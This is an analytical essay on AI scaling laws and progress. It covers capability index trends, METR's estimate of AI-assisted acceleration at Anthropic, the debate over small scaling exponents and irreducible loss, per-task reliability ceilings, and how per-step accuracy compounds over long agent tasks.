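GPT-4.5 did well for a model that answers without writing out its reasoning. It scored two points above the trend for such models, which was at 135.6 when it was released. The true margin may be larger, because GPT-4.5 is one of the ten models that set the trend and so pulls the line towards its own score. It disappointed because OpenAI had already released o1, which used reinforcement learning and longer answers to score five points more. Two months after GPT-4.5's release, GPT-4.1 matched its score at a small fraction of the price. GPT-5 then beat GPT-4.5 by 12 points,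 probably with less training compute.

None of this shows that pretraining had stopped working. GPT-4.5 scored about 11 points higher than GPT-4, but two years of better methods contributed to that gain, and OpenAI has not published how much came from compute. The episode shows that by early 2025, spending on a larger pretraining run was a poor way to raise the index score compared with the alternatives.

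### The trend since then

According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The best score among models without reasoning had risen by 6 points a year. The highest score in data up to 1 September 2026 was 162.5, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June. No model had beaten it by mid-August, but gaps of two or three months between records are common in this series. Epoch AI's dashboard still showed a rate of 14 points a year in November.

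If training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, as the dashboard's long-run figure implies, each tenfold increase came with about 9 index points before the change and 20 after it. Steady growth in training compute can't explain why progress sped up. The dashboard describes scale as dominating the story of AI progress, which may be right for the whole period since 2020. But scale doesn't explain the acceleration well unless it also includes the compute used for reinforcement learning and for generating each answer.

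Those two kinds of compute grew together, so the index does not show how much of the gain came from either of them, from model size or from better methods. Epoch AI examined four measures of progress in capabilities and found no acceleration in one of them. The date of the change is also uncertain. An earlier Epoch AI analysis placed it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model came out.

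An index of this kind also has no natural unit. A straight line on it means that the gap between one year's best models and the next year's, as measured by the tests, stays about the same. Error rates need not fall by a constant amount, and points need not all be worth the same to a customer.

### Gemini 4 Argon and the pace at Anthropic

Two accounts from autumn 2026 come closer to explaining the cause because they draw on what happens inside the companies. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gave the model a score of 53 on a different index, 23 points above Google's previous model outside its cheaper Flash series, released seven months earlier. The model was also above the company's trend on Google DeepMind's own measure. The company attributed the improvement to more compute and more organisational investment, and saw no significant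 speed-up from AI helping with its research, according to Decrypt's October article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*.

If that is correct, extra resources were still producing above-trend improvement in late 2026. But the explanation combines compute with people and priorities, and Google DeepMind didn't report training the same model with less compute or fewer people. In a later interview, which The News International reported on in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had announced the model for Google, emphasised instead AI's help in building its successors, calling it a major factor in the company's recent gains.

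METR, an outside evaluator, tried to separate the causes at Anthropic in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed eleven weeks of work with internal data and about fifteen interviews. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is based mainly on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the increase in slope at 1.9 times, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

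*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the current acceleration in AI progress. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. That estimate covers only the acceleration, so compute growing at its old rate could still be responsible for much of the underlying progress.

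Estimates of the effect range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the choice of tests and dates, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. Outsiders can't settle how large the effect is because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

There are other ways to read the public part. In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and perhaps large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning reached Anthropic later. Epoch AI's scores fit that timing. The score of Anthropic's best model rose by about 13 points a year from February 2024 to September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then until June 2026.

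Model size may also account for some of it. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a single jump at Claude Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's earlier ones, also fits well, but only if the slope afterwards is also steeper, at 1.63 times the old one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the released models could be read as one step up followed by the old pace, but argues that the scores of unreleased models rule this out.

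The three explanations have different implications for returns. A new training method can steepen a company's trend line once, and a larger model can raise its scores once. AI assistance with research could keep steepening the line, and would also make it harder to tell from release data how much compute alone contributes. Whichever explanation is right, the scores of leading models had not flattened by late 2026.

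### Telling a limit from a shortage

The shape of a curve often doesn't show why returns flatten. *Coupled Scaling* (Wang, 2026) uses a mathematical model of learning to divide avoidable loss into loss from what a system could never represent, however large it became, and loss from what it could represent but has not yet learned. More resources remove only the second kind, but it isn't always possible to separate the two using measurements over a limited range of budgets.

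A developer can learn more about why returns flatten by varying the resource that seems scarce. For example, they could train two families of models with the same recipe over the same range of compute, giving the first a fixed body of text and the second fresh text in proportion to each model's size. If only the first family has a higher loss than predicted, the cause is a shortage of text, and adding text or using the existing text better should fix it. If both families miss the prediction by the same amount, the cause is something other than a shortage of text.

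We could conclude that a limit is lasting only if models with more text, more parameters and different training methods all levelled off at the same loss. Kim and colleagues' experiment shows why testing different methods matters. Their single models approached an apparent floor for 200 million tokens, but averaging several of them brought the loss below it without any additional text.

The equivalent test for task scores uses newly written questions with carefully checked answers, and tracks the error rate instead of the score. Suppose one family of models makes 20, 10 and 5 errors per hundred answers as its compute grows in equal steps, while another makes 20, 12.5 and 8.75. Both families' scores flatten, but the first halves all its errors at each step, while the second halves only the errors above a floor of 5. If these patterns continued for a few more steps, the first family's error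 rate would fall below 1%, while the second's would approach 5% and fall no further. If the second family stayed near 5% even with different methods and better data, that floor might well be a lasting limit.

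## Do small scaling exponents put high reliability out of reach?

An error rate that never fell below 5% would rule out many uses in science and engineering. In *The wall confronting large language models*, Coveney and Succi (2025) argue that such uses are out of reach even without this floor, because each improvement takes too many resources. Both work on computer simulation, and they treat a language model as a numerical method whose error shrinks as it gets more resources. They take their exponents from controlled experiments by Kaplan and colleagues, which measured loss rather than reliability, so their argument depends on how good a proxy loss is for reliability.

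### Loss as numerical error

The argument has four steps:

1. Loss plays the part that error plays in a simulation.
2. Loss falls as a power of parameters, data or compute, with an exponent of about 0.1 or less.
3. At an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰, or about 1,000, times the resources, and cutting it to a tenth takes ten billion times.
4. Science needs far smaller errors than language models make now, so scaling can't make them reliable enough.

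An exponent of 0.1 looks so bad to Coveney and Succi because they compare it with the exponents of simulation methods. To simulate heat spreading through a metal block, a program can divide the block into a grid and calculate the temperature at each point. If the error shrinks as the power $p$ of the spacing between points, then with $G$ points in $d$ dimensions it is proportional to $G^{-p/d}$. The error falls more slowly in higher dimensions because halving the spacing takes $2^d$ times as many points. Monte Carlo methods average random samples, and their error falls as the inverse square root of the number of samples, whatever the dimension. For the common case $p = 2$, their error falls faster than a grid's above four dimensions.

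| Method | Exponent | Resources to halve the error | Resources to cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 3 dimensions, $p = 2$ | 0.67 | 2.8 times | 32 times |
| Monte Carlo | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Language model, generous exponent | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10¹⁰ times |
| Language model, 2020 compute exponent | 0.05 | a million times | 10²⁰ times |
| Grid, 1,000 dimensions, $p = 2$ | 0.002 | 10¹⁵⁰ times | 10⁵⁰⁰ times |

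The last row is included because Coveney and Succi treat a passage of 100 ten-letter words as a point in 1,000 dimensions. An exponent of 0.1 is impressive compared with that of a grid in 1,000 dimensions. Monte Carlo also works in 1,000 dimensions, but Coveney and Succi acknowledge that it is usually used to estimate averages, not to get a single outcome right, as a language model must.

They suspect that the exponents are small because language models produce rare but very large deviations, which take far more data to average out than ordinary noise. They also cite a mathematical result that chance correlations increasingly outnumber real ones as a data set grows. Neither idea gives a value for the exponent, so the argument depends on measured values.

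Coveney and Succi define a "wall" strictly as the point where more resources make results worse, and they accept that language models haven't reached one. Despite their paper's title, they don't predict that progress will stop. Coveney and Highfield (2026) repeat Coveney and Succi's conclusion in *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI* and recommend combining machine learning with physical theory.

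Coveney and Succi also admit that loss is only a "pseudo-metric". Zero error means a simulation has reached the right answer, but zero loss isn't obviously desirable. A model could approach zero loss by memorising its training text, and a slightly wrong guess at the next word often does no harm. They expect the difference between loss and error to disappear once models have to do quantitative science.

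This has some support where each question has one right answer. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, found that the loss and the error rate of small image classifiers fell at very similar rates as the classifiers grew. But the exponents in the argument come from ordinary web text, where most passages could continue in many acceptable ways. Applying them to science would require knowing how fast the loss falls on scientific answers alone and what loss corresponds to, say, one mistake in 1,000 calculations, and Coveney and Succi provide neither figure.

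### Ord's scaling paradox

The philosopher Toby Ord draws a less gloomy conclusion from the same exponents. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he defines accuracy as one divided by the loss. Under the 2020 laws, the compute required then grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the number of parameters as the 13th and the amount of data as the 11th. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needed grew that fast. Similarly, the mathematics scores in OpenAI's published chart for o1 rise in a straight line only because the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain requires multiplying the compute.

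Yet GPT-3 was plainly better than GPT-2, and GPT-4 was plainly better than GPT-3. The paradox is that scaling looks so poor on paper and has worked so well in practice. Ord offers three explanations:

- **Headroom.** The largest experiments of 2020 cost so little by the standards of big companies that developers could multiply their budgets thousands of times.
- **Value.** The benefits may rise much faster than the loss falls, especially if AI could eventually do more than half of all human work.
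- **Time.** Compute grew about fourfold a year while better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three. Together these amount to a twelvefold increase, so a year brings obvious progress even if each dollar brings little.

The first and third explain how progress could be fast despite poor returns, but they can't improve those returns. Each step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took about 70 times the compute, and Ord points out that we would expect 70 times the resources to noticeably improve almost anything. Only the second could make the spending worthwhile, but neither Ord nor Altman measures the value.

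Part of the paradox comes from the measure. If the irreducible loss is 1.69, as in the 2022 Chinchilla fit, even a perfect predictor has an accuracy of only 0.59 by Ord's definition. Chinchilla, with a loss of 1.94, already reaches 0.52. Ord notices that the Chinchilla curve isn't quite straight on logarithmic axes and concludes that scaling is even worse than a power law. But a power law that levels off towards an irreducible loss bends in the same way, even when the loss above that floor keeps shrinking at the same rate.

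### Unpredictable text is not error

The main objection to Coveney and Succi, also about the floor, is that irreducible loss is not error. The best possible model of a fair die gives each face a probability of one sixth. Its loss is 1.79 per roll, even though those probabilities are correct.

Most of a good language model's loss is of the same kind. On the 2022 constants, 87% of Chinchilla's was irreducible. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) has comparable figures for two recent open models, measured in bits per byte of text:

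| | Total loss | Estimated irreducible loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | 0.682 | 0.593 | 0.089 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | 0.638 | 0.593 | 0.044 |

The total losses differ by only about 7%, but DeepSeek's model has twice as much reducible loss as Kimi. Treating total loss as error would therefore make the models look nearly equal. The factor of two is uncertain, because the floor on loss is an extrapolation and the paper also tries a floor almost as high as Kimi's loss.

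Leaving out the floor also distorts the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fitted the losses of six Pythia models, an open family trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Fits with and without a floor gave exponents that differed by nearly a factor of two and mean squared errors that differed almost tenfold.

*Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026) puts the compute exponent for reducible loss at one sixth, close to the Chinchilla fits. With that exponent, cutting reducible loss to a tenth would take a million times the compute instead of 10²⁰ times. This is still unaffordable, since nobody can buy a million times the compute of today's largest training runs. Coveney and Succi's figures are wrong for reducible loss, which is the part that matters, but they are right that removing it through pretraining alone is very expensive.

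### The running exponent

In June 2026, Succi, Coveney and Hansen replied to the objection in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, where they call the floor a "pedestal". They first defend the comparison with simulation. They argue that a sound numerical method should converge on the right answer as its resources grow without limit, and they are reluctant to exempt machine learning from this requirement. But the model of the die has converged on the right answer, which is a set of probabilities. A language model likewise meets the requirement if its reducible loss goes to zero, even if the floor remains.

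They then accept the floor for the sake of argument and maintain that scaling is still hopelessly inefficient. If $N$ is the amount of a resource and the loss at $N = 1$ is set to 1, the loss is

$$L(N) = p + (1-p)\,N^{-\alpha}$$

where $p$ is the floor. They define a running exponent. It is the effective exponent under another name, $\alpha$ multiplied by the reducible share of the loss:

$$\alpha_{\text{run}} = \alpha \times \frac{(1-p)\,N^{-\alpha}}{p + (1-p)\,N^{-\alpha}}$$

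They use $\alpha = 1/3$, roughly the Chinchilla value for parameters or data taken separately. The running exponent starts near one third and soon drops below 0.1, even for a low floor. They conclude that the Chinchilla exponent is irrelevant to models trained on large data sets.

With a floor of 0.1, the running exponent behaves like this:

| $N$ | Reducible loss | Total loss | Running exponent | Resources to halve reducible loss |
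|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.30 | 8 times |
| 10³ | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 8 times |
| 10⁶ | 0.009 | 0.109 | 0.028 | 8 times |
| 10⁹ | 0.0009 | 0.1009 | 0.003 | 8 times |

The running exponent falls a hundredfold from the first row of the table to the last, yet every thousandfold increase in $N$ removes nine tenths of the remaining reducible loss throughout the table. The running exponent shrinks because its denominator includes the irreducible loss, which makes up more and more of the total. It does not measure how fast the reducible part falls. As a model approached perfection, its running exponent would approach zero, which would be the worst possible result if a smaller exponent meant worse scaling.

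### The dimension of the data

The reply's other argument uses a theory from Sharma and Kaplan. They treat a model as approximating a smooth surface over a space with $d$ dimensions, where $d$ is the number of independent quantities that matter for the prediction. The model divides the space into cells and covers each with a flat piece. With $N$ parameters, the cells have sides proportional to $N^{-1/d}$. The error of each flat piece is proportional to the square of the cell's side. The loss is proportional to the square of that error, and so to the fourth power of the side, which means it falls as $N^{-4/d}$.

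Succi and colleagues conclude in their reply that any data with more than 40 dimensions must have an exponent below 0.1, since 4/40 is 0.1. This gets the inequality backwards. The derivation limits how badly a model can do, so the exponent should be at least $4/d$, as they say when they introduce the formula. With 80 dimensions, the exponent should be at least 0.05, and 0.3 would be consistent with that.

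Their reading is understandable in one respect. Sharma and Kaplan expect the exponent to be close to $4/d$ in the generic case, and they found this when they trained small networks to imitate other, randomly generated networks. But they also constructed an exception by adding together two functions, one with about three dimensions and one with about five. The combined data had about eight dimensions, yet the exponent matched that of the larger function alone, because a network can learn the two parts separately.

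Language looks like another exception. In a small version of GPT-2, Sharma and Kaplan measured at least 90 dimensions, which gives a minimum exponent of 0.044. The exponent measured in 2020 was 0.076, and they describe this as "quite far from equality". Their method is unreliable above about 20 dimensions, where it usually underestimates the number.

Estimating the dimension $d$ from the exponent is no more reliable. The 2020 exponent implies about 53 dimensions, while the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34 implies about 12. *The Hamilton-Jacobi Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which uses $2/d$ instead of $4/d$ for the exponent, gets 5.7 dimensions from the Chinchilla fit.

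More seriously, using the theory to defend the running exponent contradicts the reply's own argument. Sharma and Kaplan note that a language model's loss falls towards a constant, the entropy of the data (the irreducible loss). Their exponent therefore describes the reducible part of the loss, and the reply had just dismissed that exponent as irrelevant.

Succi and colleagues add that the exponent would be smaller still for data that isn't smooth. In turbulent fluids, for example, the roughness of the flow would cut it to about a third. They don't measure how rough language is, and they present turbulence only as an analogy.

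The exponent may not depend on the data's dimension. A language model represents far more concepts than it has internal dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, argue that this interference is inversely proportional to the model's width, largely regardless of the data. In four families of open models, they found an exponent of 0.91 for width, close to the predicted value of 1. Liu and Gore also propose that the present kind of model has fixed exponents, so that better data and designs lower the curve without making it steeper. They call this a hypothesis that needs more testing. If it holds, it supports Ord's view that algorithmic progress has reduced the cost of scaling but not the rate at which the cost grows.

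### From loss to correct answers

Even a correct exponent for reducible loss doesn't measure how quickly mistakes become rarer with scale. In the Delphi family, where only scale varied, ten times the compute raised the score on school mathematics problems from at most 2% to 26%. A power law with an exponent of 0.1 wouldn't lead anyone to expect such a jump. But the models only went from hopeless to poor, and this result doesn't show how much compute it would take to get from 99% to 99.9%, the range scientists care about.

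A system can also be more reliable than the model inside it. Coveney and Succi themselves suggest letting language models propose ideas while other programs evaluate them. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of five, its attempts are independent, and a checker never makes a mistake. Twenty attempts then produce a confirmed solution about 99% of the time, with no change in the model's loss. This works for code with good tests and for formal proofs. It fails when the question doesn't contain enough information to tell a right answer from a wrong one.

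### A ceiling for each task

That case is the subject of Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, which derives a "reliability ceiling" for each task. Let $Y$ be the right answer and $X$ the input that the model receives. The entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer before anyone sees the input, and $H(Y \mid X)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The ceiling is the share that the input resolves:

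$$R^* = \frac{H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)}{H(Y)}$$

Suppose a support system has to work out which of 1,024 equally common products a customer owns. That is 10 bits of uncertainty. If the customer's message narrows it down to two products, 1 bit remains and the ceiling is 0.9.

Majumdar proves that no model's output can contain more information about the right answer than its input does. The proof uses the data processing inequality, a standard result which says that processing can lose information about something but can't create it. The theorem holds for a model of any size or design, as long as the input is the model's only source of information about the particular case.

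Majumdar's "reliability" is a share of information, though, and it doesn't correspond to success rate, consistency, factual accuracy or calibration. In the support example the ceiling is 0.9, but the best possible system has to guess between two products and is right half the time. If instead 1% of products were faulty and the messages contained no clue about which, the ceiling would be 0, but a system that always answered "not faulty" would be right 99% of the time.

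A second theorem does concern failures. If $F$ is the probability of an acceptable output, then

$$1 - F \geq \frac{H(Y) - \log(2M)}{T \log V} - R^*$$

where $T$ is the output's length in tokens, $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $M$ is the largest number of reference answers that a single output could match. For ordinary text this is a weak limit. With an entropy of about 2 per token, similar to Chinchilla's loss, and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the fraction is at most about 0.18. Once the input resolves more than 18% of the uncertainty, the formula only says that the failure rate is at least some negative number. Majumdar acknowledges that the bound is trivial for tasks whose answer is nearly determined, and analyses separately how errors build up over a long output.

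For the scientific calculations that worry Coveney and Succi, the ceiling $R^*$ is 1, the highest possible value. A well-posed problem in arithmetic or a statement to be proved determines its own answer, however hard it is. Majumdar's theorem therefore gives no reason to think that such work is out of reach, but it doesn't guarantee that any model can do it. The ceiling is also 1 for computer code if the specification is complete and we count all programs that work as the same answer.

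### What more context can change

Majumdar divides the gap between the actual ceiling and a perfect one into two parts. The resolvable gap comes from facts that exist but are missing from the input, and the subjective gap comes from matters of taste or judgement that have no settled answer. Extra context can raise the ceiling by at most the resolvable gap. In the support example, even a model a million times larger would have to guess without the serial number. Asking for it raises the ceiling from 0.9 to 1 and the best possible success rate from 50% to 100%. Searching a company's documents or running a calculation can also help by adding information to the input.

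Majumdar proves a limit on what context can do, but assumes where the line between the two gaps falls. For a wedding poem, Majumdar would count the couple's taste as subjective, and the theorem assumes that extra context adds no information about the subjective part beyond what the facts provide. But the system could ask the couple which poems they like, and their answer would help it predict which poem would please them. How much of the gap is permanent therefore depends on who is judging and what the system can ask them.

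The same reasoning applies to the irreducible loss, which Majumdar describes as the uncertainty that remains given the input. This loss is irreducible only for a fixed amount of context. For example, "My sister's name is" becomes easy to complete if an earlier page names her. The floor of 0.593 bits per byte in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* is for a context setting of 512 bytes, which is less than a page of text. A model that could read more would probably have a lower floor.

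Majumdar also derives a scaling law, but from stronger assumptions. The derivation assumes that the patterns of dependence between output tokens weaken as a power of their rank, and that their share of the prediction task also falls as a power of rank. It is therefore unsurprising that the result is a power law. Nobody has measured the two exponents independently, and the formula is flexible enough to fit almost any data. To match the 2024 refit of the Chinchilla law, the first exponent has to be about 19 if a factor for the model's architecture is exactly 1, and about 6 if that factor is 0.9.

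Majumdar compares the leading scores on public benchmarks as evidence that the ceilings exist. On most writing tests, the top models' scores are close together and well below the maximum. Where their scores on mathematics tests are close together, they are nearly perfect. The theory predicts this pattern, but it could also have other causes, such as graders disagreeing about what counts as good writing. The comparison also covers models from different developers, so it doesn't isolate the effect of scale. Majumdar concedes that the ceiling can't be observed directly.

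A better test would keep the model and the questions the same and add the missing facts in stages. If the success rate rose with each addition, missing context caused the earlier plateau, and a company could fix it without training a larger model. If the additions made no difference, the researchers could repeat the test with larger models from the same family to see whether the first one was too weak to use the facts.

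## How do small gains in accuracy change success on long tasks?

Even when a model has all the facts it needs, the effect of a lower loss on how many tasks it completes depends on how many steps a task has, whether mistakes occur independently, and whether the model can correct them. In this section, reliability means the success rate.

### From loss to test scores

Test scores often follow an S-shaped curve as loss falls. On a multiple-choice test with four options, a weak model scores about 25% by guessing. Its score barely moves as it assigns more probability to the right answers, as long as wrong answers remain more probable. The score then climbs quickly, and levels off once few questions are left to get right. Meta forecast Llama 3's scores by predicting the loss on correct answers from compute, then converting that loss into a score with a fitted S-curve. *Language Models Improve When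 Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses the same method, with a separate curve for each test.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) skipped the loss altogether in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters at Apple and related scores directly to compute:

$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

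$Q$ is the share of correct answers after an adjustment for guessing, and $A$ and $\alpha$ are constants for each test. Suppose the right-hand side starts at 4 and halves each time compute grows by a fixed factor. The score then rises from 2% to 14%, 37%, 61%, 78% and 88%. The same multiple of compute adds 24 points in the middle of the curve and only 10 near the top.

They fitted this formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error over twelve tests was 2 percentage points, but it was 5.6 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The training recipe stayed the same, so this is evidence about the effect of scale. But the extrapolation was short, and the fit left out models that scored within 5 points of guessing, which is the end of the curve where the Delphi forecasts failed.

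On many tests, scores don't improve smoothly as loss falls. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tests in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. On the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, got worse or showed no trend. Some of this irregularity comes from the experiments. One test showed no trend across models with similar losses, but showed one across another set with a wider range of losses.

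A model's average loss is also only a rough guide to its abilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same data to the same loss have similar abilities, even if they differ in size or design. Models trained on different data can have the same loss but different test scores. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) predicts scores from the losses on individual tokens, because the usual method assumes that average loss is enough to predict scores and that every test follows an S-curve.

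### All-or-nothing scores

Around 2022, researchers described some abilities of large models as "emergent", meaning that small models lacked them and larger ones seemed to acquire them suddenly. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the jump often came from how answers were scored. Suppose an answer has five tokens and counts as correct only if all five are right. If the model gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, it scores 3%. At 70% per token it scores 17%, at 90% it scores 59%, and at 99% it scores 95%. The average number of wrong tokens falls steadily, from 2.5 to 1.5, 0.5 and 0.05.

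"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested four models of the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition. Scores improved suddenly as model size increased when wrong answers were counted, but smoothly when wrong tokens were counted instead. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

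The scoring method doesn't explain every jump in performance. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that exam results began to improve only once loss fell below a certain level, even when measured by the probability of the right answer. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained on addition from different random starting values fell into separate clusters of good and bad performers, also under a continuous score.

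The all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters to users. An invoice with one wrong digit in the total is wrong, so a smooth improvement in the model can still feel sudden to them.

### Compounding over many steps

The same arithmetic applies to tasks with many steps. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability $p$, mistakes are independent, and a single mistake ruins the task. It then completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. To find the length it completes half the time, set $p^n = 0.5$ and take logarithms:

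$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

For other success rates, replace 0.5 with the rate you need:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed 50% of the time | Steps completed 80% of the time | Steps completed 99% of the time | Success on a 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 | 2.1 | less than 1 | 0.003% |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 | 90% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 | 99% |

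Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point, but it removes nine errors in ten, so the model can complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. When errors are rare, $n_{50}$, the number of steps at which the model succeeds half the time, is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles $n_{50}$. But a user who needs 99% success can rely on a 99.9% accurate model for only about ten steps.

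### An experiment with the plan supplied

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how far real models follow this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needs no outside knowledge or planning, so failures come from mistakes in carrying out the steps.

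The researchers tested several sizes of two open model families, Qwen3 and Gemma3, without letting them write out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, had made a mistake in more than half of its attempts within 15 turns. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have taken 69 turns to fail that often. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, even where both handled a single step almost perfectly. These comparisons are within a family, but each family had at most four sizes, which is too few for a scaling law, and the researchers did not fit one.

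Accuracy fell over the course of a task, contrary to the formula's assumption. Two possible causes were the growing length of the conversation and the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues altered the conversation history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history contained no errors, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still nearly perfect, but their accuracy fell as the share of errors rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it affected larger models too. One explanation is that models learn during pretraining to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

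Qwen3 models that wrote out reasoning before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct results instead of likely continuations. But the setup also removed their earlier reasoning from the record, which may have kept old mistakes from influencing them. Deleting earlier turns also helped models that answered without reasoning.

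In a further test, Sinha and colleagues asked models to add up many numbers in a single turn, and looked for the longest list they could handle with at least 80% success:

| Model | Steps in one turn | Step accuracy implied by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

An 18-fold difference in length corresponds to a difference of less than 0.2 percentage points in accuracy per step. These models come from different companies, so the gap can't be attributed to scale. The implied accuracies are only illustrative, since a model can add up a list in any order and may catch some of its mistakes.

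### Does compounding cancel out diminishing returns?

Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, and that further investment might be worth the cost if a model's value depends on the length of the tasks it completes. Under the compounding formula, a model needs 50% accuracy per step for a 50% chance of completing a 1-step task, 71% for 2 steps, 84% for 4, 92% for 8 and 96% for 16. Each doubling in length requires a smaller gain in accuracy, falling from 21 percentage points for the first doubling to 4 for the last.

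This is correct, but it leaves out how much compute each gain takes. If the accuracy of a single step followed the formula of Krajewski and colleagues, the length completed half the time would be

$$n_{50} = \frac{\ln 2}{A}\,C^{\alpha}$$

Length would then grow as a power of compute, and each extra unit of compute would add less length than the one before unless $\alpha$ were at least 1. If step errors fell only as fast as reducible loss does on the 2022 Chinchilla constants, $\alpha$ would be 0.154 and doubling the length would take 91 times the compute. Nobody has shown that step errors follow that exponent, and the Delphi models' large improvement in mathematics suggests that they may fall faster. Compounding makes each reduction in errors more valuable, but it doesn't reduce the compute needed to achieve it.

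Commercial models have improved far faster from one release to the next than the 91-fold figure implies. In METR's original data, the time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it increases only about 2.6-fold in that time, though better methods also helped lengthen the time horizon.

### The half-life of an agent

Real tasks rarely divide into equal steps, so METR measures their length by how long a skilled person takes. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of that human time. The clock runs on human working time, whatever time the agent itself needs. If $h$ is the time horizon at 50% success, the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

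$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Every additional $h$ minutes of task length halves the chance of success, as with radioactive decay. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the success rate.

Setting $S(t) = 0.8$ gives an 80% time horizon of $t = h \times \ln 0.8/\ln 0.5 = 0.32h$, about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99% success, $t = h \times \ln 0.99/\ln 0.5 = 0.0145h$, about one sixty-ninth of the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon kept doubling every seven months, the 99% horizon would take about three and a half years to reach the length of today's 50% horizon.

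The model fitted METR's early data roughly as well as METR's own curve. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, from which the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared the two curves on another set of problems and found that they ranked AI models almost identically. But the curves are close together in the middle of the range, so their agreement there only weakly supports the model's prediction at 99%.

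### Do failures occur at random?

Tasks that take people the same amount of time can carry different risks of failure for an agent. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Under the half-life model, tasks of the same length carry the same risk. METR currently runs each task six times, and with six independent runs the model would give the same result every time on fewer than 7% of tasks in this range, compared with the two thirds that METR observed.

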